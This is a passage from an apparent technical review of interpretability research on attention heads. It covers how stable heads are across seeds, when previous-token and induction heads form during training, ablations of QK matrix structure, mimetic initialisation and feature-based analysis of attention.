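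The early and late layers were the most stable. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8-layer and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually 40 to 80 percent of the way through the model, and the gap between the most and least stable layers grew with depth. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched best with a head in the same layer, though middle-layer heads more often matched best with one in a neighbouring layer.

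These scores lack a baseline for unrelated heads, which can also have similar maps. If two heads both send 60 percent of each token's attention to the first token and 40 percent to a single later token, but never the same one, their cosine is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, although they share only an attention sink. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within the same layer resemble each other more in early and late layers than in middle layers. A head in an early or late layer can therefore easily have a good match in another run, so part of the dip in the middle may reflect greater variety among heads rather than less reproducibility.

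Longer prompts lowered stability sharply, especially in the middle layers. Part of the drop follows from the architecture, because the first token can attend only to itself, which makes that row of the attention map the same in every head. That shared row alone guarantees a cosine similarity of at least 1/n on a text of n tokens, or 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50.

Layers whose query matrices had larger Frobenius norms tended to be less stable, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.82 in the two versions of GPT-2 small. AdamW made heads more stable in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models, with almost no change in perplexity. Bali and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps by limiting the growth of norms.

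Differences in how evenly heads spread their attention could also explain both findings. Larger query weights tend to produce larger attention scores and sharper attention maps, which match only if they pick out the same tokens. Nearly even maps match whatever their heads have learned, so weight decay could raise the similarity score by making attention more even, without making training runs converge on the same heads. Subtracting the average similarity between different heads of a layer from this score would help separate the two explanations. The norm of Q also depends on the coordinates a head uses internally, so the norm of the QK matrix would be a better measure.

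### What unstable heads mean for universal circuits

The universality hypothesis states that models trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits. Bali and colleagues conclude that universality is a matter of degree and that researchers should test a circuit in several training runs before treating it as general. The unstable range of depths matters for the IOI circuit because, in GPT-2 small, that range contains the circuit's induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 and S-inhibition head 8.10.

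However, Bali and colleagues didn't look for the IOI circuit in their retrained models. The circuit could recur even if no single head had a close match, because two heads in one model might share a function that a single head performs in another. Path patching on the retrained GPT-2 models, whose weights are public, would directly test whether the circuit recurs.

They also removed heads one at a time and measured the effect on perplexity. Unstable heads seemed to matter relatively more in later layers, but the correlations within each layer were small and noisy. The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads. They measured its stability with centred kernel alignment, which checks whether two models place the same inputs close together or far apart. Its values are on a different scale from the cosines between attention maps, so they don't show how much more stable the residual stream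 is.

### Consistent timing, varying position

Trott studied one type of head, the previous-token head, in 36 Pythia models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott ran every model on English stories and measured how much attention each head gave to the preceding token.

In models of all four sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the highest-scoring head of every model explained 95 percent of the variance. Larger models developed such heads slightly earlier and more abruptly, and their best heads scored higher.

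Trott concludes that previous-token heads appear at consistent points in training but not in consistent positions. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest of these heads tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, they tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but there was little consistency in their exact relative depth.

The models all belong to one family and share the same training data, so the shared timing may not extend to other models. There are no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, a critical point in training, which hides smaller differences between seeds. Trott identified the heads only by their attention, without testing whether the models use them.

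The result also suggests caution about Bali and colleagues' smaller models, whose training ended at 2 billion tokens, about when previous-token heads form in Pythia. If heads form at a similar point in these models, unfinished training could explain some of the instability. But the GPT-2 models were trained for longer, and their middle layers were still less stable.

Even if a type of head forms at a consistent time in training, a capability may not arrive all at once. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the probability a model assigns to the correct next token rises abruptly on individual examples, but at different times for different examples of the same task. In a copying task, most models still relied on many of the same heads across examples.

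### Models that find the largest number

In very small models, researchers can read the whole algorithm from the weights and check whether each seed learns it. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention-only layer with one head, so the comparison doesn't require matching heads between models. It uses token-by-token tables, which don't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream.

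The table below gives the mean and standard deviation across seeds. The score table lists the attention score from each number to every other number, and the output table lists how attending to each number changes every number's logit.

| Quantity | Value across 151 seeds |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.92 ± 0.15% |
| Largest singular value of the score table | 7,800 ± 380 |
| Second-largest singular value of the score table | 13 ± 3 |
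| Rise in attention score when the attended number is larger by 1 | 1.236 ± 0.056 |
| Average gap between diagonal and other entries of the output table | 21.7 ± 0.8 |

The score table is almost rank one. Its main query direction is nearly constant, so the attending number hardly affects the score. Its main key direction rises steadily with the attended number, and each increase of 1 in that number multiplies the attention by e^1.236, or about 3.4. Given the numbers 3, 9, 10 and 11, the head puts about 73 percent of its attention on 11.

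The output table then copies the number the head attends to, because its diagonal entry is the largest for every attended number above about 6. Copying can fail for smaller numbers, but one of them is the correct answer in only about 0.01 percent of sequences. The position-dependent parts of both tables are negligible, and removing the one that affects attention leaves accuracy unchanged.

Gross and colleagues used this description to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. A proof that treats attention and copying separately guarantees 95 percent accuracy on average, while checking all 16.8 million possible inputs takes about four million times as many operations. A shorter proof that also uses the near rank-one structure of the score table guarantees only 68 percent. Such proofs must assume that everything the description leaves out combines in the worst possible way. These omissions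 are small, but they accumulate from component to component, which Gross and colleagues consider a major obstacle to applying the method to larger models.

### Positive, negative and dummy heads

A second small task shows what recurs when a model has several heads. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer attention models on prompts of 40 examples. Each example pairs a vector x of five numbers with a value y, a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The weights of the sum change from prompt to prompt, and the model must predict y for a new vector, x*.

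After training, the relevant block of each head's QK matrix is a number ω times the identity matrix, so an example's attention score is ω(x·x*). The relevant row of the OV matrix uses only the example's y, which it multiplies by a number μ. Each head therefore contributes μ times a weighted average of the y values.

In every active head, ω and μ have the same sign. When both are positive, the head attends to examples that resemble x* and adds their y values. When both are negative, it attends to examples that point the opposite way and subtracts their y values, which also helps the prediction because reversing x reverses the expected y.

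Models with two heads learn one of each, with ω ≈ ±0.13 and μ ≈ ±3.5. For such a small ω, the attention share of an example is approximately

(1/40) × (1 + ω(x − x̄)·x*)

where x̄ is the average of the 40 vectors. Adding the two heads cancels the constant part and doubles the rest, so the prediction is about

2μω × the average of y(x − x̄)·x*.

The factor 2μω is about 0.91. Apart from the subtraction of x̄, this is the prediction given by one step of gradient descent starting with all the weights of the sum at zero. A one-head model can't cancel the constant part. It learns ω ≈ 0.52 and μ ≈ 1.42 instead, and predicts less accurately.

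With four heads, one run produced a positive head, two negative heads, and a dummy head with ω and μ near zero. The two negative heads had nearly the same ω, so their attention maps were nearly identical and only the sum of their μ values mattered. Training can divide that sum between them in any proportion. Dummy heads don't appear in every run, but all models with two or more heads learn nearly the same predictor. Comparing the models head by head would therefore understate how similar they are.

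He and colleagues report that these patterns appear early in training, persist to the end and recur from different random initial weights.

### What carries over to language models

Copying is the pattern from the max-of-K models that most clearly appears in language models too. Many heads in language models have output tables with a strong positive diagonal, as the heads in the max-of-K models do. Language models can probably also divide one job among several heads, since GPT-2 small has several name movers.

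The simple QK matrices in the regression models do not carry over to language models. O'Desky's survey found that a typical language-model head spreads its strength over dozens of directions rather than one. A multiple of the identity matrix is also easy to recognise in the regression models only because their inputs are raw numbers in fixed coordinates. Language models learn their own coordinates, and their heads receive vectors that earlier layers have changed.

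Even the negative heads are only superficially alike. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small attends to what matches its query and has a negative output, whereas a negative head in the regression models attends to what is most opposed to the query.

Each of the two small tasks also has one simple solution that a single layer can carry out. Training can produce nearly the same matrices from different seeds under these conditions, but this is not evidence that heads in a large model will match as closely across seeds.

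### Li's Pythia checkpoints

Researchers can train a model with different random seeds to see whether a pattern recurs, and compare checkpoints from a single run to see when it arises. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), the Pythia project released 154 checkpoints for each model size, covering training from the random initial weights to 300 billion tokens. Li examined 22 of these checkpoints for each of two models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. In each model, Li chose the strongest previous-token head at the end of training and traced it back to the start.

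Li tracked the rotational share D of the QK matrices and the sine share, which is the share of each head's RoPE terms that distinguishes forward from backward distances. The table combines the results for both models.

| Training tokens | Attention and behaviour | QK matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 billion | no previous-token attention | all heads at the random baseline, with a median D of 0.61 |
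| 1 to 4 billion | previous-token attention forms, followed by induction | the chosen head's sine share rises from among the lowest in its model to the top tenth |
| 4 to 300 billion | the heads keep their roles | median D falls to 0.395 in one model and 0.453 in the other |

The change in the middle period was abrupt. Between steps 512 and 1,000, the chosen head's attention to the previous token rose from 0.37 to 0.95 in both models. Over the same interval, its sine share rose from about the 3rd or 4th percentile to between the 90th and 99th, and its key composition with the later induction heads strengthened.

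The jump in percentile looks larger than the change in the weights. Over all of training, the sine share rose only from 0.500 to 0.578. Heads start out so close together that a small change can move one past most of the others.

Li had preregistered the question of whether the spectrum could be used to identify the future previous-token head before it formed, and found that it could not. At step 512, the head already placed 37 percent of its attention on the previous token, but its sine share was still among the lowest in the model. Li concludes that, at the resolution the checkpoints allow, the signature and the behaviour appear together. The values at step 512 suggest that the behaviour may have come slightly first.

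The head comes to rank high in D only after the circuit has formed, because that is when most other heads become less rotational. An analyst tracking D during training could not detect the head until it was already working, and would learn more from its attention maps. In a finished model, D and the sine share can still help locate previous-token heads without running the model on any text.

Singular values also keep changing long after these heads form. *Diffract* (2026) reports that the singular values of attention weights follow the random-matrix distribution at the start of training, and that a heavy tail of large values begins to form after 20 billion tokens. The comparison with Pythia is loose because the models differ and *Diffract* measured no training budget smaller than 20 billion tokens for the model in question.

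Li's evidence for the sequence of events comes from one head in each of two closely related models, and the failed prediction applies only to the spectral measures Li tried. Trott's results do not rule out other early signs. The position of previous-token heads depends on the seed, so the initial weights may already make some heads more likely than others to take on this role, in a way these measures do not detect.

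## Experiments that remove, forbid or impose a pattern

Checkpoints show when a pattern appears, but researchers have to change a pattern to find out whether it matters. They can delete it from a trained model, which tests whether that model uses it. They can forbid it during training, which tests whether a model could do without it. Or they can build it into the initial weights, which tests whether it helps a model learn. The results can differ, because a model may rely on a pattern even though it could have learned another in its place.

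### Deleting half of a QK matrix

Li removed either the symmetric or the antisymmetric part of the QK matrix from one head of GPT-2 small at a time, and measured how much the model's loss, in nats, rose on ordinary text. A rise of 0.01 nats increases perplexity by about 1 percent. The rises from removing the symmetric part added up to 2.60 nats over all 144 heads, compared with 0.39 nats for the antisymmetric part. Removing the antisymmetric part from any single head raised the loss by at most 0.02 nats.

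The result for head 5.1, an induction head, was very different on a test of induction. Keeping only its symmetric part raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77 nats. The next-largest increase, about a fifteenth as large, came from previous-token head 4.11. Removing the antisymmetric part of induction head 5.5 or 6.9 raised the loss by only about 0.03 nats. None of Li's spectral measures predicted which heads would be affected.

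Head 5.1's dependence may have less to do with direction than it seems. Suppose an induction head matches a token, which the model encodes along a vector u, with a copy that head 4.11 has written along an orthogonal vector v. The QK matrix is then a multiple of uvᵀ, and its symmetric and antisymmetric parts each supply half of the score for the match. If the matching position originally leads 50 others by 6, it gets 89 percent of the attention. Deleting either part halves the lead to 3, and the position then gets only 29 percent. Doubling the remaining part would show how much of the damage comes from weaker scores.

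Deleting the antisymmetric part also replaces each score with the average of two scores, one from the later token to the earlier and one from the earlier to the later. A decoder never attends from an earlier token to a later one, so training has not directly shaped the second kind of score. Later layers may therefore receive vectors unlike any in training, and the loss can rise for this reason as well as because useful information is missing.

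### Removing direction from RoPE

In RoPE models, Li deleted the sine terms of the score, which distinguish forwards from backwards, from one head at a time. A single plane that turns by 1 radian per token shows what this does to a previous-token head. At a distance of r tokens back, its score is

cos(r − 1) = 0.54 cos r + 0.84 sin r,

which is largest at r = 1. Without the sine term, the score is 0.54 for the current token and only 0.29 for the previous one.

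In each of the three RoPE models, the deletion that damaged induction most was in one of the two heads with the highest previous-token scores:

| Model | Head | Loss on the induction test, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.26 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Head 14.26 has the second-highest score in Llama 3 8B, behind a first-layer head that Li considers too early to supply the induction heads. Between 92 and 99 percent of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01 nats. The result is convincing because Li had identified the likely heads in advance, and choosing at random would pick such heads in all three models about once in 75 million attempts.

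Li's claim that this eliminates induction is too strong, because a model that could only guess at random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of more than 10 nats. Most of the ability survives, probably because other heads also provide input to the induction heads. Li found that deleting the sine terms of several other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect, which also suggests that these heads can substitute for each other.

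### Deleting it from every head at once

Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, removed the same part from all 720 heads of GPT-2 Large at once. They split the table of scores for each text rather than the weight matrix. Apart from GPT-2's query and key constants, the two splits are equivalent, because the symmetric part of the scores comes from the symmetric part of the matrix. They also kept only the strongest singular directions of one part while leaving the other intact. The unmodified model's perplexity was 14.1.

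| Directions kept in the reduced part | Perplexity, antisymmetric part reduced | Perplexity, symmetric part reduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 985 | 12,034 |
| 4 | about 22 | about 500 |
| 8 | 18 | 88 |
| 32 | 14.6 | 15.2 |

The symmetric part again matters more, but the model needs both. Removing the antisymmetric part from every head raises the loss by 4.2 nats, about eleven times Li's total for GPT-2 small, although GPT-2 Large has only five times as many heads. The models and texts differ, but compensation between heads could explain much of the gap. Other heads can often take over when one fails, as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit, but they can't if they have all lost the same part. Effects measured one head at a time can therefore understate how much a model depends on a pattern.

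Two features of the experiment make its results harder to interpret. First, the symmetric part is larger than the antisymmetric part in all but 48 of the heads, so deleting it removes more of the score. Deleting the same amount from each part would be a fairer comparison. Second, the scores include the query constant that helps produce GPT-2's attention sink. The constant's contribution, which favours the first token, divides equally between the two parts, so removing either part halves it, whereas Li left the constants unchanged.

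### Masks over singular directions

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) intervened on units smaller than half a matrix. They split every attention and feed-forward matrix of GPT-2 small into singular directions and gave each direction an adjustable strength between 0 and 1. With the model's weights frozen, they trained these strengths to reproduce the original predictions while keeping as few directions as possible. A suppressed direction in the OV and feed-forward matrices receives its value from an altered prompt, as in activation patching, while one in the QK matrices is removed without replacement.

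The experiments covered three tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), continuing a number with a larger one, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, original and reduced model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 79%, 70% | 77% |
| Larger number | 4.8% | not reported | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 77%, 75% | 86% |

The reduced models for the IOI and pronoun tasks are reasonably faithful, but an exact match of 33 percent doesn't support the claim that pruning had minimal impact on the number task. GPT-2 small also has about 37,000 singular directions by this method's count, so 8.7 percent is still more than 3,000.

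The singular directions come from the weights, but the selection of which ones to keep is learned from the task's sentences. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values instead reproduced the model's predictions much less well, so a direction's singular value is a poor guide to its importance for a task. The comparison doesn't show that singular directions are the right units, because masks trained on some other set of directions might do equally well.

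Heads with known roles in the IOI circuit kept more of their directions than other heads. In name mover 9.6, one direction separates names from action words such as "went", another responds most strongly to a name's first mention, and the strongest direction responds almost only to the first token of the text. Ahmad and colleagues also changed the strength of directions that favour "he" or "she" and could flip the model's choice every time. This intervention is better causal evidence than the masks, which show only that a set of directions is enough to imitate the model on one type of sentence. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the causal role of most individual directions remains unclear.

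### Editing QK matrices to reduce hallucination

An edit meant to improve a model can also test whether a spectral pattern matters. When vision-language models describe images, they sometimes mention objects that aren't there. In *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026) suspected that the strongest singular directions of QK matrices carry general expectations, such as which objects usually appear together, and that these can override the image. They deleted the top one or three directions from every head in the middle third of the layers. Because several heads share each key matrix in these models, they changed only the query matrices.

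The table gives their main hallucination score, for which lower is better.

| Model | Unedited | Top directions deleted | Random directions deleted | Top symmetric directions deleted | Top antisymmetric directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.44 | 28.56 | 31.33 | 29.53 | 31.60 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.81 | 33.23 | 33.97 | 33.43 | 33.98 |
| Pixtral-12B | 34.14 | 33.81 | 34.00 | 34.10 | 35.09 |

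The average reduction of 4 percent comes mostly from Qwen, the model on which Tiwari and colleagues chose most of their settings. The score fell by 9 percent in Qwen, 1.7 percent in InternVL3 and 1 percent in Pixtral. Tiwari and colleagues attribute hallucination mainly to the symmetric part, but deleting that part's top directions made almost no difference in Pixtral.

The random control removes the same number of directions but less of the matrix, because randomly chosen directions usually have smaller singular values than the top ones. Removing more random directions until both edits had the same norm would test whether the top directions matter for any reason besides their size.

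Editing late layers had no effect on the hallucination score. Editing early layers appeared to remove hallucination completely, but only because the captions no longer mentioned any recognisable objects. The middle-layer edit did not reduce hallucination this way, since Qwen's captions mentioned slightly more objects after it (2.67 on average, up from 2.54). It did reduce general ability somewhat. On MMMU, a test of questions about images, Qwen's score fell from 51.6 to 50.8 and Pixtral's from 45.4 to 43.1.

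It is less clear why the edit works. In Qwen, average attention to the image didn't change in the edited layers but rose by about 0.4 percentage points in later, unedited ones. Tiwari and colleagues propose that this small shift accumulates over a caption of about 200 tokens. However, when they fed both versions of the model the same captions, the edit didn't make wrong objects specifically less likely or increase attention to the image just before an object's name. The edit is also less precise than it appears, because these models use RoPE, so the top directions of QᵀK may not be the top ones at every distance between tokens.

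### Training with the pattern forbidden

Removing a pattern from a trained model shows that its other parts have come to depend on it, but a model that never had the pattern might have learned another solution. To test this, Li trained two-layer attention-only models with four heads per layer. Each training sequence had its own random rule for which token follows which, and the next token matched this rule 90 percent of the time. Because the rule changed with each sequence, the model had to look up what had followed the current token earlier in the sequence, which requires induction.

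Li added loss penalties that almost eliminated either the antisymmetric part of the QK matrices or RoPE's sine terms, and ran each condition with five different seeds.

| Positional scheme | Penalised part | Steps until induction formed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | none | 600 | – |
| Learned vectors | antisymmetric part | 1,740 | 2.9 times |
| RoPE | none | 940 | – |
| RoPE | antisymmetric part | about 1,560 | 1.66 times |
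| RoPE | sine terms | about 1,300 | 1.4 times |

Every penalised model eventually did the task as well as the unpenalised ones, so none of the forbidden patterns was necessary for this task. Li had not expected the symmetry constraint to hinder models with learned position vectors more than the other constraints did, because the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2 and similar models are not especially rotational. Li suggests that small models find an antisymmetric solution first, and that language models reach a more symmetric one after far more training.

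The RoPE results show how a model can work around a constraint. Heads with a symmetric QᵀK kept their sine terms, which QᵀK doesn't contain, and favoured the previous token just as unpenalised heads did. When Li penalised the sine terms instead, the heads combined cosine terms from several planes into a score that still peaked one token back. Such a score has an equal peak one token ahead, but this has no effect in a decoder because the causal mask hides later tokens.

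The loss of a useful pattern may not explain all of the delay. Under RoPE, penalising the antisymmetric part barely changed how heads used position, yet it still delayed induction by two thirds. Any extra penalty may slow early training, and penalising an irrelevant property with similar strength would measure this effect. The delay for learned vectors is much larger, so it probably also reflects the loss of an easy solution.

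These models are tiny and have one task, so we can't infer from them how much worse a language model would perform if a pattern were forbidden. Li points to Reformer, a language model that uses one matrix for both queries and keys, as evidence that larger models can also be trained with symmetric QK matrices.

Jamil and Kapadia tried the opposite constraint on language models with 125 million parameters. They forced the scores between different tokens to be antisymmetric and allowed only a learned reduction in each token's score on itself. Perplexity rose from 27.9 to 31.1, or to 37.4 if they also removed layer normalisation. Under this constraint, two positions with identical vectors always score zero on each other, so a head can't match them unless something else, such as position, distinguishes them. The 12 percent increase with normalisation is small considering that GPT-2 Large fails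 completely without its symmetric part.

When Jamil and Kapadia then deleted parts of the trained model without normalisation, the ordering reversed. Deleting the antisymmetric part raised perplexity from 35 to 699, while deleting the reductions in self-scores raised it only to 81. They interpret this as the structure that emerges once the two functions are separate. But the design guarantees much of this result, because deleting the antisymmetric part of this model deletes every score between different tokens.

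### Building the pattern in from the start

If a pattern helps a model learn, supplying it in the initial weights should speed up training or improve the result. Saponati and colleagues found this for symmetric QK matrices in encoders. Trockman and Kolter had tried the same approach earlier, in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023), with two patterns they saw in trained vision transformers. The QK matrices resembled a positive multiple of the identity matrix, and each layer's combined OV matrix resembled a negative multiple. Rotating the residual stream leaves any multiple of the identity unchanged, so these patterns don't depend on a model's arbitrary coordinates.

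They called the method mimetic initialisation. It starts from

QᵀK ≈ 0.7Z + 0.7I and OV ≈ 0.4Z − 0.4I

where I is the identity matrix and each Z is a different random matrix. An SVD then splits the products into their factors, keeping only as many directions as a head has room for in the QK case. With a QK matrix near the identity, tokens attend to tokens with similar vectors. If the model also uses sine and cosine position vectors, which are similar for nearby positions, each image patch initially attends mostly to itself and its neighbours.

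Trockman and Kolter tested each ingredient on CIFAR-10, a small image-classification dataset.

| Initial weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both patterns | 91.4% |
| QK pattern only | 89.2% |
| OV pattern only | 87.2% |
| Neither pattern | 87.4% |
| Both patterns, random position vectors | 88.7% |
| Both patterns, OV sign reversed | 89.7% |
| Attention weights and position vectors from a pretrained model | 91.2% |

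The OV pattern helped only when combined with the QK pattern. Together they worked as well as attention weights copied from a trained model, so on this dataset a simple formula provided most of the benefit of copying. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the gain was 2.8 to 4.1 percentage points with a simple training procedure but only about 0.5 with one designed for vision transformers. Good initial weights seem to matter less when the training procedure already works well.

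Language models gained less than vision models. The diagonals in GPT-2 often have the opposite signs to those in vision models, negative in the QK matrices and positive in the OV matrices. Starting a language model from the vision pattern still lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 28.87 to 28.21, whereas imitating GPT-2's positive OV diagonals brought no improvement. Initial weights can therefore help even when they do not resemble those of trained models of the same kind, so a successful initialisation is weak evidence that a trained model uses the pattern.

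*Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) later extended the method to Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens. Initial weights that made a Mamba layer behave like a simple form of attention helped it learn to copy much faster and generalise better. The layer still behaved like attention after training, so in this case the pattern was not just a temporary aid to learning.

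Trockman and Kolter (2026), in *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*, returned to CIFAR-10 and found that starting from the attention patterns still helped after longer training. A similar method for feed-forward networks, which gives their first matrix a small nonzero average, helped mainly in short runs. In trained vision transformers, they also found a clear tendency for corresponding entries of a feed-forward network's two matrices to have opposite signs, much like those of the value and output matrices. Building this pattern into the initial weights brought no benefit.

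## Attention heads described through learned features

Ahmad and colleagues could switch individual singular directions on and off, but a singular direction comes from one matrix and may not match any single thing the model represents. Feature-based methods start with the model's representations instead. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from the residual stream, and an analyst then uses a head's matrices to work out which pairs of features make the head attend and which features it writes.

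### The score as a sum over pairs of features

An autoencoder approximates the vector at position i as

xᵢ ≈ b + Σₘ fₘ(xᵢ) dₘ

where dₘ is the direction of feature m, fₘ(xᵢ) is its activation (how strongly it is present) and b is a constant vector. Only a few activations are nonzero at any position. Substituting this for both vectors in the attention score, and leaving out the division by the square root of the head width, gives

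sᵢⱼ ≈ Σₘ Σₙ fₘ(xᵢ) fₙ(xⱼ) (dₘᵀ QᵀK dₙ) + terms that contain b.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues call this QK attribution in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). The expression dₘᵀ QᵀK dₙ is a virtual weight. It depends only on the head's matrices and the dictionary, so it stays the same when the text and its feature activations change. The virtual weight still depends indirectly on data, because the autoencoder learned its dictionary from the model's activations. Adding the autoencoder's error as a term makes the sum exact.

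*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits each query and key into an average and a deviation from it, which divides the attention score into four parts. The part that combines the average query with a key's deviation shows which tokens the head favours regardless of the query. The part that combines a query's deviation with the average key adds the same amount to every position's score, so the softmax cancels it.

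On the output side, the amount that feature n at position j contributes to feature t at position i is

Aᵢⱼ fₙ(xⱼ) (dₜᵀ OV dₙ).

The attention share Aᵢⱼ and the activation of feature t depend on the text, but the virtual weight in brackets does not. Kamath and colleagues compute the product of all three for every head in a layer to find which heads carry a connection between two features. Under RoPE, the virtual weights for the attention score also change with the distance between tokens. They describe the method for attention without this dependence on distance.

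The same notation explains why Elhage and colleagues' eigenvalue tests worked. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes a copying head as mapping each feature X to a different feature, say(X), which makes the model output X. In small models, token embeddings approximate the X features and unembeddings approximate the say(X) features, so the token table U(OV)E is roughly diagonal, with positive eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of the OV matrix alone might not reveal copying at all. If every say(X) direction were orthogonal to every X direction, a matrix that mapped each X to say(X) would have only zero eigenvalues.

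### Autoencoders on attention outputs

Early work used learned features to describe only the outputs of attention layers. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) concatenated the outputs of the 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 small into one vector and trained an autoencoder on it. Each feature direction consists of 12 slices of 64 numbers, one slice for each head. They calculated a head's share of a feature as the norm of its slice divided by the sum of the norms of all 12 slices.

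They read the ten features with the largest shares for every head. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, so they estimate that about 90 percent of heads do at least two unrelated things. The estimate is rough because a reader can miss a theme that the ten features have in common. The shares also depend on a head's internal coordinates. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix leaves the model's output unchanged but doubles the numbers the autoencoder receives from that head, which tends to lengthen its slices. Multiplying each slice by the head's output matrix before measuring it would remove this dependence.

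Kissane and colleagues checked some of their conclusions without autoencoders. Head 10.2 copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and helps complete the random-looking characters at the end of picture links. On both tasks, removing it hurt performance more than removing any other head in layer 10.

They also found that heads 5.1 and 5.5 behave differently, although both are labelled induction heads. Head 5.1 mainly responds when at least two consecutive tokens match an earlier passage, while 5.5 needs only one. When they changed one token in natural examples so that only one token still matched, the induction score of 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but that of 5.5 was still 0.43. In Li's ablations, 5.1 also depended strongly on the antisymmetric part of its QK matrix, while 5.5 hardly did.

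### Why a head attends where it does

Output features can't explain attention maps, so Kamath and colleagues applied QK attribution to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Given a text about visiting Aunt Mary Sue that ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". In the heads responsible, the feature for "Mary" on the query side interacts with a feature for "token after Mary" on the key side. Features for names of aunts and uncles also interact across the two sides. The cross terms between these two pairings are weak, so the heads combine at least two independent matches.

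In a similar example with "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys at "Sally", and the model stopped repeating the name. They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. When they held the other heads' attention maps fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that later heads otherwise compensate.

With this method, Kamath and colleagues also found a mechanism they had not expected. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model seems to check directly whether the colour fits the fruit, rather than first working out the banana's colour and then comparing the two colours. Some heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and discordance heads do so when they don't. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance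 heads, while "red" and "banana" does the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

Kamath and colleagues report that the eigenvalues of the QK matrix are mostly positive in concordance heads and mostly negative in discordance heads, a rare link between a head's spectrum and its function. They give no figures for this, and they first found the heads through their behaviour. In Li's survey of GPT-2 small, a larger positive share of the spectrum was also associated with duplicate-token attention and induction. A positive spectrum therefore suggests that a head matches related things, but doesn't show whether it checks facts or looks for repeated words.

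QK attribution explains attention scores, but the share of attention a position receives also depends on the scores of all the other positions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes output features of heads in GPT-2 small with rules such as "if '://' came earlier and the current token is 'com', activate". One feature follows this rule at the end of web addresses unless "twitter" also occurs in the text, because that word draws attention away from "://". In first-layer heads, inserting such a distracting word lowered the average activation, and adding more copies lowered it further. Examples that strongly activate a feature would rarely reveal these exceptions, because nothing suppressed the feature in them.

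For most features, about 100 simple rules gave a good description, though they worked less well in later layers. Friedman and colleagues looked for features that both attract attention and affect the output, but the features that do one may be different from those that do the other. For example, a head could detect that the previous token is an adjective by attending to that token because of its position and then copying the information that it is an adjective. Position would then appear only in the description of the head's QK matrix, and adjectives only in the description of its OV matrix.

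### Features that use several heads

If heads were the natural units of attention, binding each feature to a single head should cost little. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic update from 2025, tested this with multi-token transcoders. A multi-token transcoder imitates an attention layer in three steps:

1. It detects features at each position.
2. It moves each feature to other positions using a weighted sum of the attention maps of the layer's heads. The weights are learned separately for each feature.
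3. It converts the features that arrive at a position into the layer's output there.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Features that perform induction relied mainly on known induction heads, and features with similar head weights often had related functions. When they allowed each feature only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. These single-head features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

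They took this as moderate evidence for superposition across heads, in which a layer spreads one behaviour over several heads that each contribute to other behaviours too. But the unrestricted transcoder is also more flexible because its weights can be negative. Many of its features subtract attention to the previous token from attention to the current one, which no single attention map can do. Part of the gap may reflect this flexibility rather than how the model spreads behaviours across heads.

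A second experiment suggests that layers also share representations. An autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, both of which contain clear induction heads, needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. If the layers carry the same information, the joint autoencoder can use one feature where the separate ones need two, and this alone would explain the halving. Shared information wouldn't show that heads in the two layers compute anything together.

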